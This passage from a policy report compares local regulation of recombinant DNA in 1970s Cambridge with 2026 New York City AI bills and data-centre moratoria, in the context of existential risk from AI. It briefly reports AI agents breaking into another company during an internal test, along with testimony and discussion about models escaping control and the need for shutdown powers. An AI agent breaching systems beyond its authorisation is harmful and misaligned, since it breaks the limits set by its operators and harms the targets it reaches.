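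Congress tends to act when state laws have begun to conflict but have not yet become entrenched. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought in September 2025 that AI had not reached that point. California, New York and Illinois have since passed AI laws, but these overlap so heavily that a developer could probably meet most of the disclosure requirements with a single safety plan.

Car emissions offer the most hopeful precedent for safety advocates. California acted first and other states threatened to follow, so manufacturers asked for a national standard because they feared having to meet many different ones. They eventually accepted two, the federal standard and California's. Vermont's law on labeling genetically modified food is a warning that Congress can also use a national standard to weaken a state's. But that law was easy to dismiss because most experts agreed that modified food posed no extra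 risk, whereas AI experts disagree about the risks of AI.

### One rule or many

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions. About 94 per cent of the saving is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, so it provides little evidence about the few that deal with frontier models. In 2025 alone, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131.

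The financial burden of state frontier laws would depend on a developer's size. If every state passed one and each cost a company $5 million a year, the total of $250 million would be about 0.4 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July, but half the revenue of a developer that earns $500 million a year. The extra cost would be far lower if the laws stayed similar. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, is more convincing when he argues that legal requirements can conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online-safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so.

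Delay also hurts the industry. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that the longer Congress waits, the more state laws accumulate and the harder they are to override.

Sanders and Schneier reply that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with different state rules, and that AI companies comply with stricter ones in Europe. They think states have the advantage of acting faster and being closer to the people affected. Hodges and Cochrane (2025) reach a similar view in *A Federalist Approach to AI Policy*, from the conservative Heritage Foundation. They opposed the moratorium partly because ten years is a very long time in AI, and they want states to test ideas and learn from failures.

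Hodges and Cochrane also suggest that states and the federal government issue competing charters. A developer could choose a charter, follow its conditions and gain some protection from lawsuits and from other states' rules. This approach suits existential risk badly because the state that issued the charter would gain the business while everyone else would share the danger, so states would be tempted to require less of developers. They propose minimum federal protections to prevent this, but safety would then depend mostly on that minimum.

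The chance to learn from failure is a good reason to let states try different rules on chatbots or hiring software, but not on catastrophic risks. Many defenders of state power accept this distinction. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to handle children's safety and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association took much the same position on 22 November.

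But Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports. The two positions are consistent if the state bill is a stopgap until Congress acts.

The case for a single authority is stronger for the power to shut down a model than for reporting duties. A company can send the same incident report to ten states with little extra work, but a shutdown order from any one of them might stop a model that people use across the country. If each of the ten had a 2 per cent chance a year of halting a safe model by mistake, the chance that at least one would do so is about 18 per cent. But if each had a 30 per cent chance of acting on a real danger, the chance that at least one would act is about 97 per cent. These figures assume that states act independently, and the true ones would differ because states would influence one another.

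How many states should have the power to shut down an AI model depends on which mistake would be worse. Wrongly stopping a model for a few days costs money and may interrupt important services, while failing to stop one that is escaping could be irreversible. That favours giving the power to more than one authority, at least until a federal official has it and has shown a willingness to use it. Congress could limit the harm from wrongful shutdowns by letting a single federal court review state shutdown orders within a day or two.

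## City councils: Cambridge in 1976 and New York in 2026

A city has much less legal power than a state, and a developer can leave it more easily. Even so, Cambridge, Massachusetts, a city of about 100,000 people, passed the country's first local law on recombinant DNA in February 1977, while Congress was still debating the issue. In the autumn of 2026 the council of New York City, which has more than eight million people, considered doing something similar for AI.

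### How Cambridge halted the experiments

In 1976 Harvard planned to convert part of a building into a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest of the NIH's four levels of physical containment. Some Harvard biologists objected. On 8 June the Boston Phoenix, a weekly newspaper, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover and reported that several officials expected some microbes to escape.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci disliked Harvard and had once proposed turning Harvard Yard into a car park, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. He called a public hearing for 23 June, the same day the NIH issued its Guidelines. Residents picketed city hall with signs reading "No Recombination Without Representation". When councillors asked the scientists whether there was zero risk, they answered in probabilities, which reassured few people. Cambridge Day recounts that Councillor Saundra Graham took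 the dispute as a warning, reasoning that scientists must be deeply divided if politicians had to settle a scientific question.

After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), by a Boston group of politically radical scientists, calls it a "good faith" moratorium, which suggests that the council relied on the universities to cooperate. The universities did cooperate, and the council later extended the halt by another three months.

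Research at lower containment levels continued at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Science for the People thought this was a serious mistake because the permitted experiments had almost no physical barriers and nobody had measured whether they were safer. The group also complained that Harvard had arranged the speakers on both sides at both hearings. It wanted a national halt to all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them in nature.

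The halt delayed the universities' research very little. MIT's new laboratories were ready in late December, so it lost about six weeks at most, and Harvard's would not be ready until June, The Harvard Crimson reported. It is easier for a city to persuade universities to delay experiments that they cannot yet begin than to persuade a company to stop a training run that has already cost a billion dollars.

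Bob Neer, who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that residents took the scientists' willingness to pause as a sign that the work was dangerous, which the scientists had not expected. Residents saw no other reason for scientists to accept limits. AI companies that pause and issue warnings can expect the public to draw the same conclusion.

### The citizens' review board

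The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to study the hazards and advise it. The board had nine members according to Science for the People, writing at the time, and seven according to Cambridge Day. None of the members did biological research. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. Daniel Hayes, a former mayor, chaired the board.

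The board ran itself like a jury and met twice a week for four months. It heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for another 25 hours. Meanwhile, the universities' scientists showed council representatives round their laboratories, set up stalls in the street and debated on the radio. Their opponents campaigned too, and one residents' committee wrote to a local newspaper that a DNA accident could be worse than a nuclear explosion because death would come more slowly.

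In December the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. Experts at the Falmouth meeting agreed the following June that the standard laboratory bacterium was harmless, so the board had reached a sound conclusion before the best evidence was available.

The board seems to have understood the subject, because it found specific gaps in the NIH's rules and proposed ways to fill them. It is still hard to know how much credit its judgement deserves. Cambridge Day reports that the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument, and a panel of lay people might have sided with the better speakers.

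The Cambridge board is an example of the deliberative methods that Cremer and Kemp favour. It had plenty of time, a fairly narrow question, and a detailed set of federal rules to start from. A similar panel on AI could start from California's shutdown plan or the FRONTIER Act. It would have more trouble getting evidence, because much of what is known about frontier models stays inside the companies that build them.

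A narrow question can also leave out some risks. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked on recombinant DNA at the time, says the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored the possibility of someone using the technique as a weapon.

### What the ordinance added to the NIH's rules

The council voted on 7 February 1977. Vellucci proposed banning the research completely. When that failed, he voted for the ordinance, which passed 9–0, but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed it, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

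The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH Guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies without a federal grant. It also added several requirements:

- **Weaker organisms.** All P3 experiments needed at least EK2 biological containment, whereas the NIH let some purified DNA through with P3 and the ordinary laboratory strain.
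- **A ceiling.** Nobody could do experiments that needed more than P3 with EK2. That ruled out "shotgun" experiments with primate DNA, for which the NIH required either P4 or EK3.
- **A check on relaxation.** If the NIH lowered the containment level for an experiment, a city committee had to approve the change before it applied in Cambridge.
- **Monitoring.** Laboratories had to test new organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect whether they survived in workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city's health commissioner.
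- **An outsider.** Each institution's biohazards committee needed a community member whom the city's health board had approved. The NIH introduced a comparable rule almost two years later.

The check on relaxation is the cleverest of these. The NIH both funded and regulated the research, so it had some reason to loosen the rules too soon, but Cambridge did not have to follow when it did. States could use the same device if Congress passed an AI law with floor preemption, since their rules would not automatically weaken if the federal rules later did.

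A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee reviewed each proposal, visited laboratories and took reports of violations. Its members lived near the laboratories they checked, whereas the NIH relied on scientists' own reports.

The fine for a violation was $200 a day, or $73,000 for a whole year, which Harvard could easily have paid, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory. That was a more immediate threat than the NIH's power to withhold a grant, since the NIH took eighteen months to do so in Martin Cline's case.

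The fiercest argument that night was over Vellucci's proposal that Harvard and MIT pay for the committee, at $11,000 to $24,000 a year. Councillor Francis Duehay replied that an institution should not pay its own regulator. The same problem arises when AI companies hire their own auditors.

Barbara Ackerman, the councillor who had guided the ordinance through, thought a ban would have been useless. "The city can't stop it," she said, predicting that scientists would do the work "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. She was probably right, but Harvard and MIT could hardly move their campuses to avoid extra paperwork and a stricter choice of bacteria, so the city had power over them as long as it set requirements they could accept.

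### Other towns and the first companies

Ackerman also expected other cities to take an example of regulation more seriously than a ban. According to Cambridge Day, two states, Maryland and New York, and eight other cities passed laws of their own. The cities included Berkeley and Emeryville in California, Princeton in New Jersey and Amherst in Massachusetts.

These laws never became a national system, and a company could still work outside them almost anywhere in the country. But the cities provided a tested example. By the time companies wanted to use recombinant DNA in manufacturing, Cambridge had a committee that had been reviewing work with it for several years.

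Biogen announced in 1980 that it planned to move to East Cambridge, and the following year the council voted 8–1, with Vellucci opposed, to extend its ordinance to large-scale commercial work. The Harvard Crimson reported that companies would have to accept annual inspections, provide health checks for employees, give advance warning of riskier research and pay for a professional enforcement staff. "Why should we pay for the profits of private industry?" Councillor Graham asked. The arrangement largely answers Duehay's objection, because the companies would pay for enforcement but the city would be responsible for it.

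Biogen opened its laboratory in 1983, and many others followed. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold city permits for biological research. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks Cambridge's experience and clear rules helped attract Biogen. They may have, but companies that wanted to hire molecular biologists had an obvious reason to settle between Harvard and MIT. The safer conclusion is that the rules did not drive the industry away.

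That still counts against the common claim that any local regulation will make companies leave. But the Cambridge rules were, in Neer's words, "pretty easy to follow", and they let companies do most of what they wanted. The Cambridge case is therefore weak evidence about how an AI company would respond to a city rule that delayed its best model by six months.

### New York's hearing

On 25 September 2026 Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's council, announced a package of AI bills and called all 51 members to a joint hearing on 5 October. *New York City writes bill to rein in AI* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the council had not held such a hearing since 2022. Menin invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (the new name of Elon Musk's xAI).

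None of the five came. *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento* (Key4biz) reports that four of the companies agreed to send other people to testify under oath after Menin threatened them with subpoenas. Anthropic chose Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The others chose staff who work mainly on policy: Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, Alice Friend of Google and Shane Cahill of Meta. *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) also lists three former employees as witnesses: Jacob Coxon, Alex Turner of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI.

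Coxon told the council that AI companies "move fast, break things, fix them later", an approach he said works for a photo-sharing app but not for AI. He said AI systems would soon be able to do the research that improves them. He thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI on the current path, and that this could end in extinction. An oath gives a witness a strong reason to be truthful about what he saw at work, but it does not make his forecast more accurate.

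In the sharpest exchange of the day, KSAT reports, Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Dwyer said she did not know. She added that a 1, 10 or 20 per cent chance would be equally unacceptable, and that nobody should train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people could keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best".

That seems a little harsh. "I don't know" is probably the honest answer, and the rest of what Dwyer said is more useful than a percentage because someone can check whether OpenAI writes down such a case before it trains a model. The council could ask to see the one for GPT-6.1 Astra, whose October release OpenAI shelved.

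SpaceXAI resisted for longer. *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk’s SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026) reports that Menin subpoenaed the company on 28 September, the first time she had used that power. According to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*, the company replied that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend. After the council threatened to ask a state judge to enforce the subpoena, the company testified by video on 16 October, 18 days after receiving it, which is quick for a city dealing with one of the richest companies in the country.

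The company sent Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who manages its government relations, to the hearing. Devin Kim, who says SpaceXAI fired him for raising safety concerns, told the hearing that only three of its 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she knew nothing about his dismissal or allegations, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Menin said in closing that the company's testimony was not credible, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX*.

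The exchange exposed a weakness of hearings. A subpoena can force a company to send a witness, but if the company chooses the witness, it can send someone who can truthfully say they know very little. The council would learn more by demanding documents or naming the engineers it wants to question. Kim's figure, for instance, should be easy to check against staff records.

Much of the second hearing was also about a harm that has little to do with extinction. Menin showed that Grok, the company's chatbot, could produce a sexualised image of her within seconds, which is a good reason to regulate Grok.

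The first hearing lasted nearly ten hours, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety*, or about 12 minutes for each of the 51 members if divided equally. The Cambridge board spent more than seven times as long as that hearing on testimony alone, and then had to agree on recommendations. New York could appoint a similar board without any new power over developers, and could afford to pay its members.

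The hearing was still worth holding because other authorities can use the testimony, which the New York City Council described as the first given publicly under oath since the recent incidents. California's attorney general can compare Dwyer's answers with the incident reports that OpenAI filed with the state, and congressional committees can compare them with the internal records they may demand from January.

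### What New York's bills would do

The council is considering ten bills. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion article that opposes much of the package, describes the main ones.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Intro 2602 | Ban the sale or deployment of an AI model in the city without outside validation and a shutdown mechanism |
| Intro 2600 | Let people sue a developer if someone exploits its poor safeguards to cause foreseeable harm |
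| Intro 2603 | Require companies to disclose information about AI tools, and ban misleading claims about safety |
| Intro 2605 | Pay whistleblowers a share of the fines the city recovers |

Other proposals deal with incident reports, the privacy of chatbot users and AI-generated images of public officials. No vote on any of the ten had appeared in the news by late November. On 12 November the council banned surveillance pricing, in which a business uses personal data to charge customers different prices. Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* gives the vote as 44–5. That law protects shoppers and was not part of the AI safety package.

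Intro 2602 matters most for existential risk. Under it, an outside validator would assess a model's data quality, bias, decisions, privacy and security. The list does not include loss of control, though the city's Cyber Command, which protects its computer systems, could add requirements. A validator could therefore approve a model that treats job applicants fairly without testing whether it tries to escape.

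The shutdown requirement addresses existential risk more directly. According to Shore News Network, a human operator would have to be able to turn the model off. But neither description of the bill mentions a power for city officials to order a shutdown, which California's plan would provide. Without that power, a developer could choose not to turn its model off. The requirement might also make it illegal to offer a downloadable model in the city, because the developer cannot turn off copies that run on other people's computers.

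A company that broke the rule would pay up to $25,000 "per instance". Menin has said that each agent in a swarm would count separately. At its July rate, Anthropic took in $25,000 in revenue about every 12 seconds. A swarm of 1,000 unvalidated agents would cost $25 million, or about three and a half hours of revenue. If a court instead counted each of 100,000 customers as an instance, the penalty would be $2.5 billion, or two weeks of revenue. The council should define "instance", because the size of the penalty depends much more on how instances are counted than on the $25,000 figure.

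The reward for informants has a similar problem. Under one of the proposals, a person whose complaint led to a penalty could receive 25 per cent of what the city recovered, or $6,250 for a single instance. An AI researcher with valuable unvested shares would not risk them for that amount, though Coxon gave his up without any reward.

AlleyWatch's main concern is small businesses. Intro 2602 covers anyone who "deploys" a model, and it is unclear whether that includes an accounting firm that uses an AI assistant. Google, which has about 14,000 employees in the city, can afford more compliance staff, but a 14-person start-up cannot. The council could meet this objection fairly easily by putting the heaviest duties on large developers, as New York State's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 do. This would lose little protection against extinction, since small firms do not train frontier models.

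New York already has some experience with outside audits of AI. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes Local Law 144 of 2021 as the first American law on automated hiring tools. The law requires employers that use these tools to publish an independent bias audit. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits at only 18. Employers decide whether the law covers their software, so nobody knows how many of the other 373 broke it. A law on frontier models would cover far fewer companies but require auditors with much rarer skills.

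The city has more control over the AI that it uses itself. In November 2025, the New York City Council (2025) announced a bill that would require a city office to publish a list of the AI systems it had assessed before agencies deployed them. The assessments could give the city some trained staff, though the systems agencies buy for office work are unlikely to be the most dangerous ones.

### What each city could reach

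The table compares Cambridge's ordinance with Intro 2602 on the five tests.

| | Cambridge, 1977 | New York, Intro 2602 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every recombinant DNA laboratory in the city | Models sold or deployed in the city |
| Information | City committee reviews proposals and visits laboratories | Outside validators assess models |
| Force | $200 a day and closure | $25,000 per instance |
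| Speed | Halt 29 days after the Phoenix story, law after eight months | No reported vote two months after the bill appeared |
| Aim | Escape of a harmful organism | Bias, privacy and security, plus a shutdown mechanism |

Cambridge could regulate the dangerous activity itself, because any organism that escaped from Harvard would come from a room that a city inspector could enter. New York has AI companies' offices and millions of their users, but developers mostly train their models elsewhere. Menin points out that the city already regulates barber shops and nail salons. AlleyWatch replies that a barber shop has an address in the city, while a company may build an AI model in one state, train it in another and host it in a third.

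In July, during an internal test, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company based in New York. Intro 2602 would probably not have applied to those agents, because OpenAI was not selling them to anyone in the city.

New York has a large market. About 2.5 per cent of Americans live there, and its banks and law firms are heavy users of software. If the city provided 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, leaving would cost the company $1.3 billion a year at July's revenue rate, more than six times the maximum value of its contract with the Defense Department. A developer would therefore pay for a validation costing a few million dollars. Once it had built a shutdown mechanism for New York, it might as well use it everywhere.

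If validation took months, however, the developer could release the model in the rest of the country and add New York later. New Yorkers would wait longer for the product, but a model that escaped in Texas would endanger them as much as everyone else.

The bills would also face legal challenges. Cities in New York cannot pass laws that conflict with state law, and a judge might decide that the RAISE Act prevents them from setting their own rules on frontier models. Limits on burdening trade between states would threaten a rule about training elsewhere more than one about sales in Manhattan. The council says its bills apply to companies that have premises in the city and serve its residents, according to the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal. That interpretation would make the bills easier to defend, but a developer might then avoid them by closing its New York office.

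Congress could settle much of this. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states and cities from adding their own rules on outside audits, so it would probably have displaced the validation requirement in Intro 2602. A shutdown mechanism was not among the three areas the bill reserved for the federal government, so that part of Intro 2602 might have survived. Trahan's rewrite would leave more room for strict local rules, depending on its final wording.

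OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so it resembles the Cambridge of 1976 more than New York does. But California's SB 53 overrides any city rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco no longer has the power that Cambridge used. Even without SB 53, the city could not inspect training at the companies' offices, because the models are trained in data centres elsewhere. The towns that host those data centres have some control through their zoning laws.

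## Local decisions on data centres

A town can often refuse permission for a data centre where AI models would be trained, though it has no say in how developers train them. Local governments used this power widely in 2026. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose restriction in 40.

### How a town stops a project

American states give towns and counties power over land use by delegating part of their authority to protect public health, safety and welfare. A zoning code divides land into districts and lists what owners may build in each. If the code allows data centres in a district, an owner can build one there "by right", without a public hearing. Aurora, Illinois, had no category for data centres, so for years officials approved them as warehouses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026).

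Local governments can tighten their control in several ways:

- Case-by-case approval: Loudoun County, Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, ended building by right and now requires special approval for each project.
- A temporary halt, or moratorium: officials stop accepting or approving applications while they write new rules, typically for about a year.
- A cap: the zoning code limits a site's electrical demand, often to 25 megawatts, or its physical size.
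- A referendum: residents vote on a ban or a cap, or give themselves a vote on future projects. In April 2026 Port Washington, Wisconsin, became the first American municipality to require voter approval for data-centre tax incentives above $10 million, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*.

Courts usually accept temporary halts. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that 32 months of halts on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, though it advised special scepticism about halts longer than a year. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) explains that judges also expect a local government to study the problem and write permanent rules, and may strike down a halt if it does neither. Many halts also look vulnerable because they do not define what they restrict. This was true of 59 per cent of the 348 texts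 Bommarito analysed.

States can take away local governments' power to restrict data centres. Bommarito finds that Virginia and Pennsylvania do not allow local moratoria, and that West Virginia barred local rules on data centres in 2025. Sometimes a threat is enough to prevent a local halt. KBIA's *Temporarily banning data centers draws interest from some state, local officials* (2026) reports that commissioners in Hood County, Texas, rejected a proposed halt after a state senator threatened legal action.

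The biggest limit on local governments is that a new rule seldom applies to a project that already has its approvals. Most states protect the developer's "vested rights" in such a project, and a government that ignored them might have to pay compensation. A town therefore has to act before it approves the project, which may be before most residents have heard of it.

Residents of Lysander, near Syracuse in New York, heard in time about a developer's proposal for a 300-megawatt data centre on 120 acres there. Assuming each Nvidia H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site could run about 210,000 of them. Together, they could perform 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in about two weeks.

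On 7 May 2026 more than 350 residents came to a Lysander town board meeting, and the board voted unanimously for a six-month halt, according to the Rockefeller Institute. In July the state paused environmental permits for up to a year for data centres of 50 megawatts or more. Even if the town let its halt lapse in November, the developer might have to wait until the summer of 2027 for state permits, and by then Lysander could have stricter zoning. Neither halt was a rejection of the project, and the developer could wait, shrink it below 50 megawatts or look for land elsewhere.

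### What voters decided on 3 November

The National Law Review describes the 41 measures as the largest group of local votes on data centres so far. Supporters of restrictions won every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters declined to add an extra review for industrial projects. Earlier tallies showed 33 or 36 wins because counting had not finished.

The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading, since the article counts at least six localities that voted for outright bans. Most of the measures were in Ohio, and the most common kind in the Midwest was a cap on electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. Other places limited building size, protected farmland, required voter approval for large projects, changed tax incentives or adopted short moratoriums, some lasting 180 days. One of the strictest measures,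 in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban, reversible only by another public vote, on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

Some local votes concerned specific companies. In Piqua, Ohio, about 67 per cent of voters backed a charter amendment aimed at Meta's planned 1.4-gigawatt campus, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. Piqua voters also removed the mayor and two other commissioners from office. In Ashville, Ohio, about 82 per cent rejected a deal with the developer EdgeConneX, but a state board will decide whether the company can build its 800-megawatt gas plant.

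Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects, estimates that the measures directly affect at least 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), counting only projects with a reported size. Most of that is in Piqua. The votes may have a larger effect by influencing local officials elsewhere, who now know that they can lose their jobs for approving a data centre.

A cap of 25 megawatts excludes the giant data centres that strain a local grid, but sites within the cap could still be used for dangerous computing. Assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a 25-megawatt site could run about 18,000 H100s and perform 10^26 operations in a little over five months. OpenAI and Anthropic have already been seeking projects of 20 to 30 megawatts while their largest sites face delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*.

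### What states did

Maine nearly became the first state to halt new large data centres. In the spring of 2026, its legislature passed a bill that would have stopped new projects of 20 megawatts or more until late 2027 and set up a council to study their effects, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers* (Urwin, 2026) quotes her as saying that she would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project with strong local support in the town of Jay.

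New York's legislature passed a one-year moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Kathy Hochul instead issued an executive order in July that set the threshold at 50 megawatts, which DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026) calls a compromise. State officials are to use the year to write stronger standards on electricity, water and the environment.

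The Texas pause affected far more planned capacity but was much shorter. In August Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the state's main grid while the grid operator audited them. On 21 September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them permits. Scripps News' *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaign groups then noticed the agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

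Abbott lost the election on 3 November, and the agency resumed issuing permits about two weeks later. His office had told the agency that the grid operator had finished collecting information, although the full findings were not due until 10 December. The first new permit appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion project, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026). Other developers hurried to get theirs before Gina Hinojosa takes office on 19 January, because she has promised a new halt until the legislature passes protections.

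The governors of New York and Texas imposed their halts quickly by not waiting for their legislatures, but a governor can lift such a halt just as easily. Hinojosa needs a law for lasting rules, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate.

### How many bans there are

Published counts of local bans range from 69 to more than 400, mainly because researchers count different things. The table compares figures from Bommarito, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans are rapidly multiplying across the US*, The Information's *The 300-Plus Bans and Moratoriums Threatening the U.S. Data Center Boom*, and an audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

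| Who counted | Figure | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Data Center Moratorium Tracker, spring 2026 | 69 | Jurisdictions with 50 active halts and 4 permanent bans, plus proposals and expired halts |
| National League of Cities, 2026 | 76 | Local governments that at least attempted a halt or ban, most of them successfully |
| Bommarito, April 2026 | 222 | Communities that halted data centres, solar farms, wind turbines or battery storage |
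| The Information, June 2026 | More than 300 | Bans and moratoria |
| SemiAnalysis, September 2026 | More than 400 | Local legal measures in 17 states, not all of them enacted |

The dates of the counts also matter, because towns were adopting halts so quickly. Of the 213 measures that Bommarito could date, local governments enacted 130 in the first four months of 2026. Even the largest count is probably incomplete. It covers 17 states, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

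Dollar figures are no easier to use. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* covers two years of local opposition of every kind, including lawsuits and protests, and Bommarito dates the figure to early 2025. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) attributes the same $64 billion to bans and restrictions by more than 100 local governments. Most of the bans came after the estimate, so they cannot have caused those delays.

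### How much computing the halts delay

News reports after the election said that more than 300 local bans had delayed only 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts would come online by 2027. Both figures come from the SemiAnalysis audit, which checked individual projects against the halts that might affect them. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* (2026) gives the details, which differ from the later reports in several ways.

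The firm thinks halts will probably delay three projects with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts. Local halts account for only about 1.5 gigawatts of this, and New York's statewide pause for the other 0.8. The total excludes the Texas permit pause. The firm's forecast of 38 gigawatts covers the whole country in 2027 alone and measures the power available to the computers themselves.

The delayed projects total 2.3 gigawatts, about 11 per cent of the 21 gigawatts planned in areas under a halt. For local halts alone, the share is 1.5 out of about 20 gigawatts, or 7.5 per cent. A percentage of the 2027 figure of 38 would be meaningless, because the delayed projects were not necessarily due that year.

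According to the audit, many halts have little effect on planned data centres because some expire before a project needs its next approval and many cover places where nobody plans to build. Michigan had 45 enacted halts that affected almost no planned capacity, and Google's campus there is on land already zoned for data processing. SpaceX plans a data centre near Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city removed from its limits, so the city's halt does not apply.

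A Pennsylvania township was able to delay a project by the developer NorthPoint because it adopted a moratorium before the company applied for a special exception. If Bommarito is right that Pennsylvania towns have no power to impose moratoria, even a legally doubtful moratorium can delay a developer by months.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of data-centre construction, so it has an interest in these questions. In November it cut its forecast of 2030 spending on AI chips, partly because of delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). Some of those delays may be unrelated to local politics.

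Rystad Energy, an energy research firm, reaches a similar view of the halts by another method. Its *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026) forecasts that the United States will add 121 gigawatts of data centre capacity from 2027 to 2030, or about 30 a year. The table gives Rystad's estimates of delayed capacity in weeks of construction at that average rate.

| Scenario | Effect on capacity | Equivalent in construction |
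|---|---|---|
| No new pause in Texas | About 1 gigawatt delayed nationwide | Under 2 weeks |
| Texas pause until new rules in September 2027 | About 3 gigawatts delayed | 5 weeks |
| Pauses last another year | 170 gigawatts installed at the end of 2029 instead of 177 | 12 weeks |

Rystad expects developers to finish most of the delayed capacity by the end of 2030. It also forecasts that slow construction will push nearly a third of the capacity it expects for 2027 and 2028 past its planned year, far more than the pauses will. In *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built*, Goldman (2026) attributes the slow construction to shortages of materials, chips and electrical equipment. A pause may therefore add no delay to a project that is already waiting for a transformer.

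Larger figures usually describe what governors might do. Cleanview calculates that 158.6 gigawatts, or 41 per cent of the country's planned capacity, is in states whose governors or governors-elect have promised or imposed a pause. Much of that capacity may never be built anyway, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. Requests to join the Texas grid total more than five times the most power it has ever supplied.

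### Whether projects simply move

A developer that meets resistance in one county can try another. The AI Now Institute warns in *Bans and Moratoriums* that developers may respond to restrictions by targeting neighbouring states with weaker ones. Archie Hall of The Economist, quoted in Tom's Hardware, guesses that halts affect where data centres are built more than whether they are built.

Computing can move a long way from its users. Data centres around Phoenix and Las Vegas serve almost all of California's new demand, according to a property analyst in the Los Angeles Times' *The other anti-data center movement* (2026). But California's industrial electricity costs more than twice the national average, so electricity prices probably explain more of this shift than local bans do.

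A developer that moves a large data centre project to another state may lose a year or more, because it has to find land, fibre-optic cables and a great deal of power again. Moving gets harder as more places adopt restrictions. But some states still welcome the industry. Candidates who favoured a halt lost in Oklahoma, Florida and Alabama, and counties in West Virginia cannot pass one.

A data centre moved to another state would still be under federal law, but American inspectors could not reach one moved abroad, which could make a dangerous training run harder to find. Cleanview notes that Google announced a $15 billion investment in Malaysia in the week of the election, but calls the timing a coincidence.

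### Whether local halts reduce existential risk

Local governments usually pause data centres for reasons other than existential risk. When DeKalb County in Georgia did so in July 2025, it cited diesel fumes, water demand, stormwater, noise and electricity rates. Residents elsewhere give similar reasons, though some also distrust AI itself.

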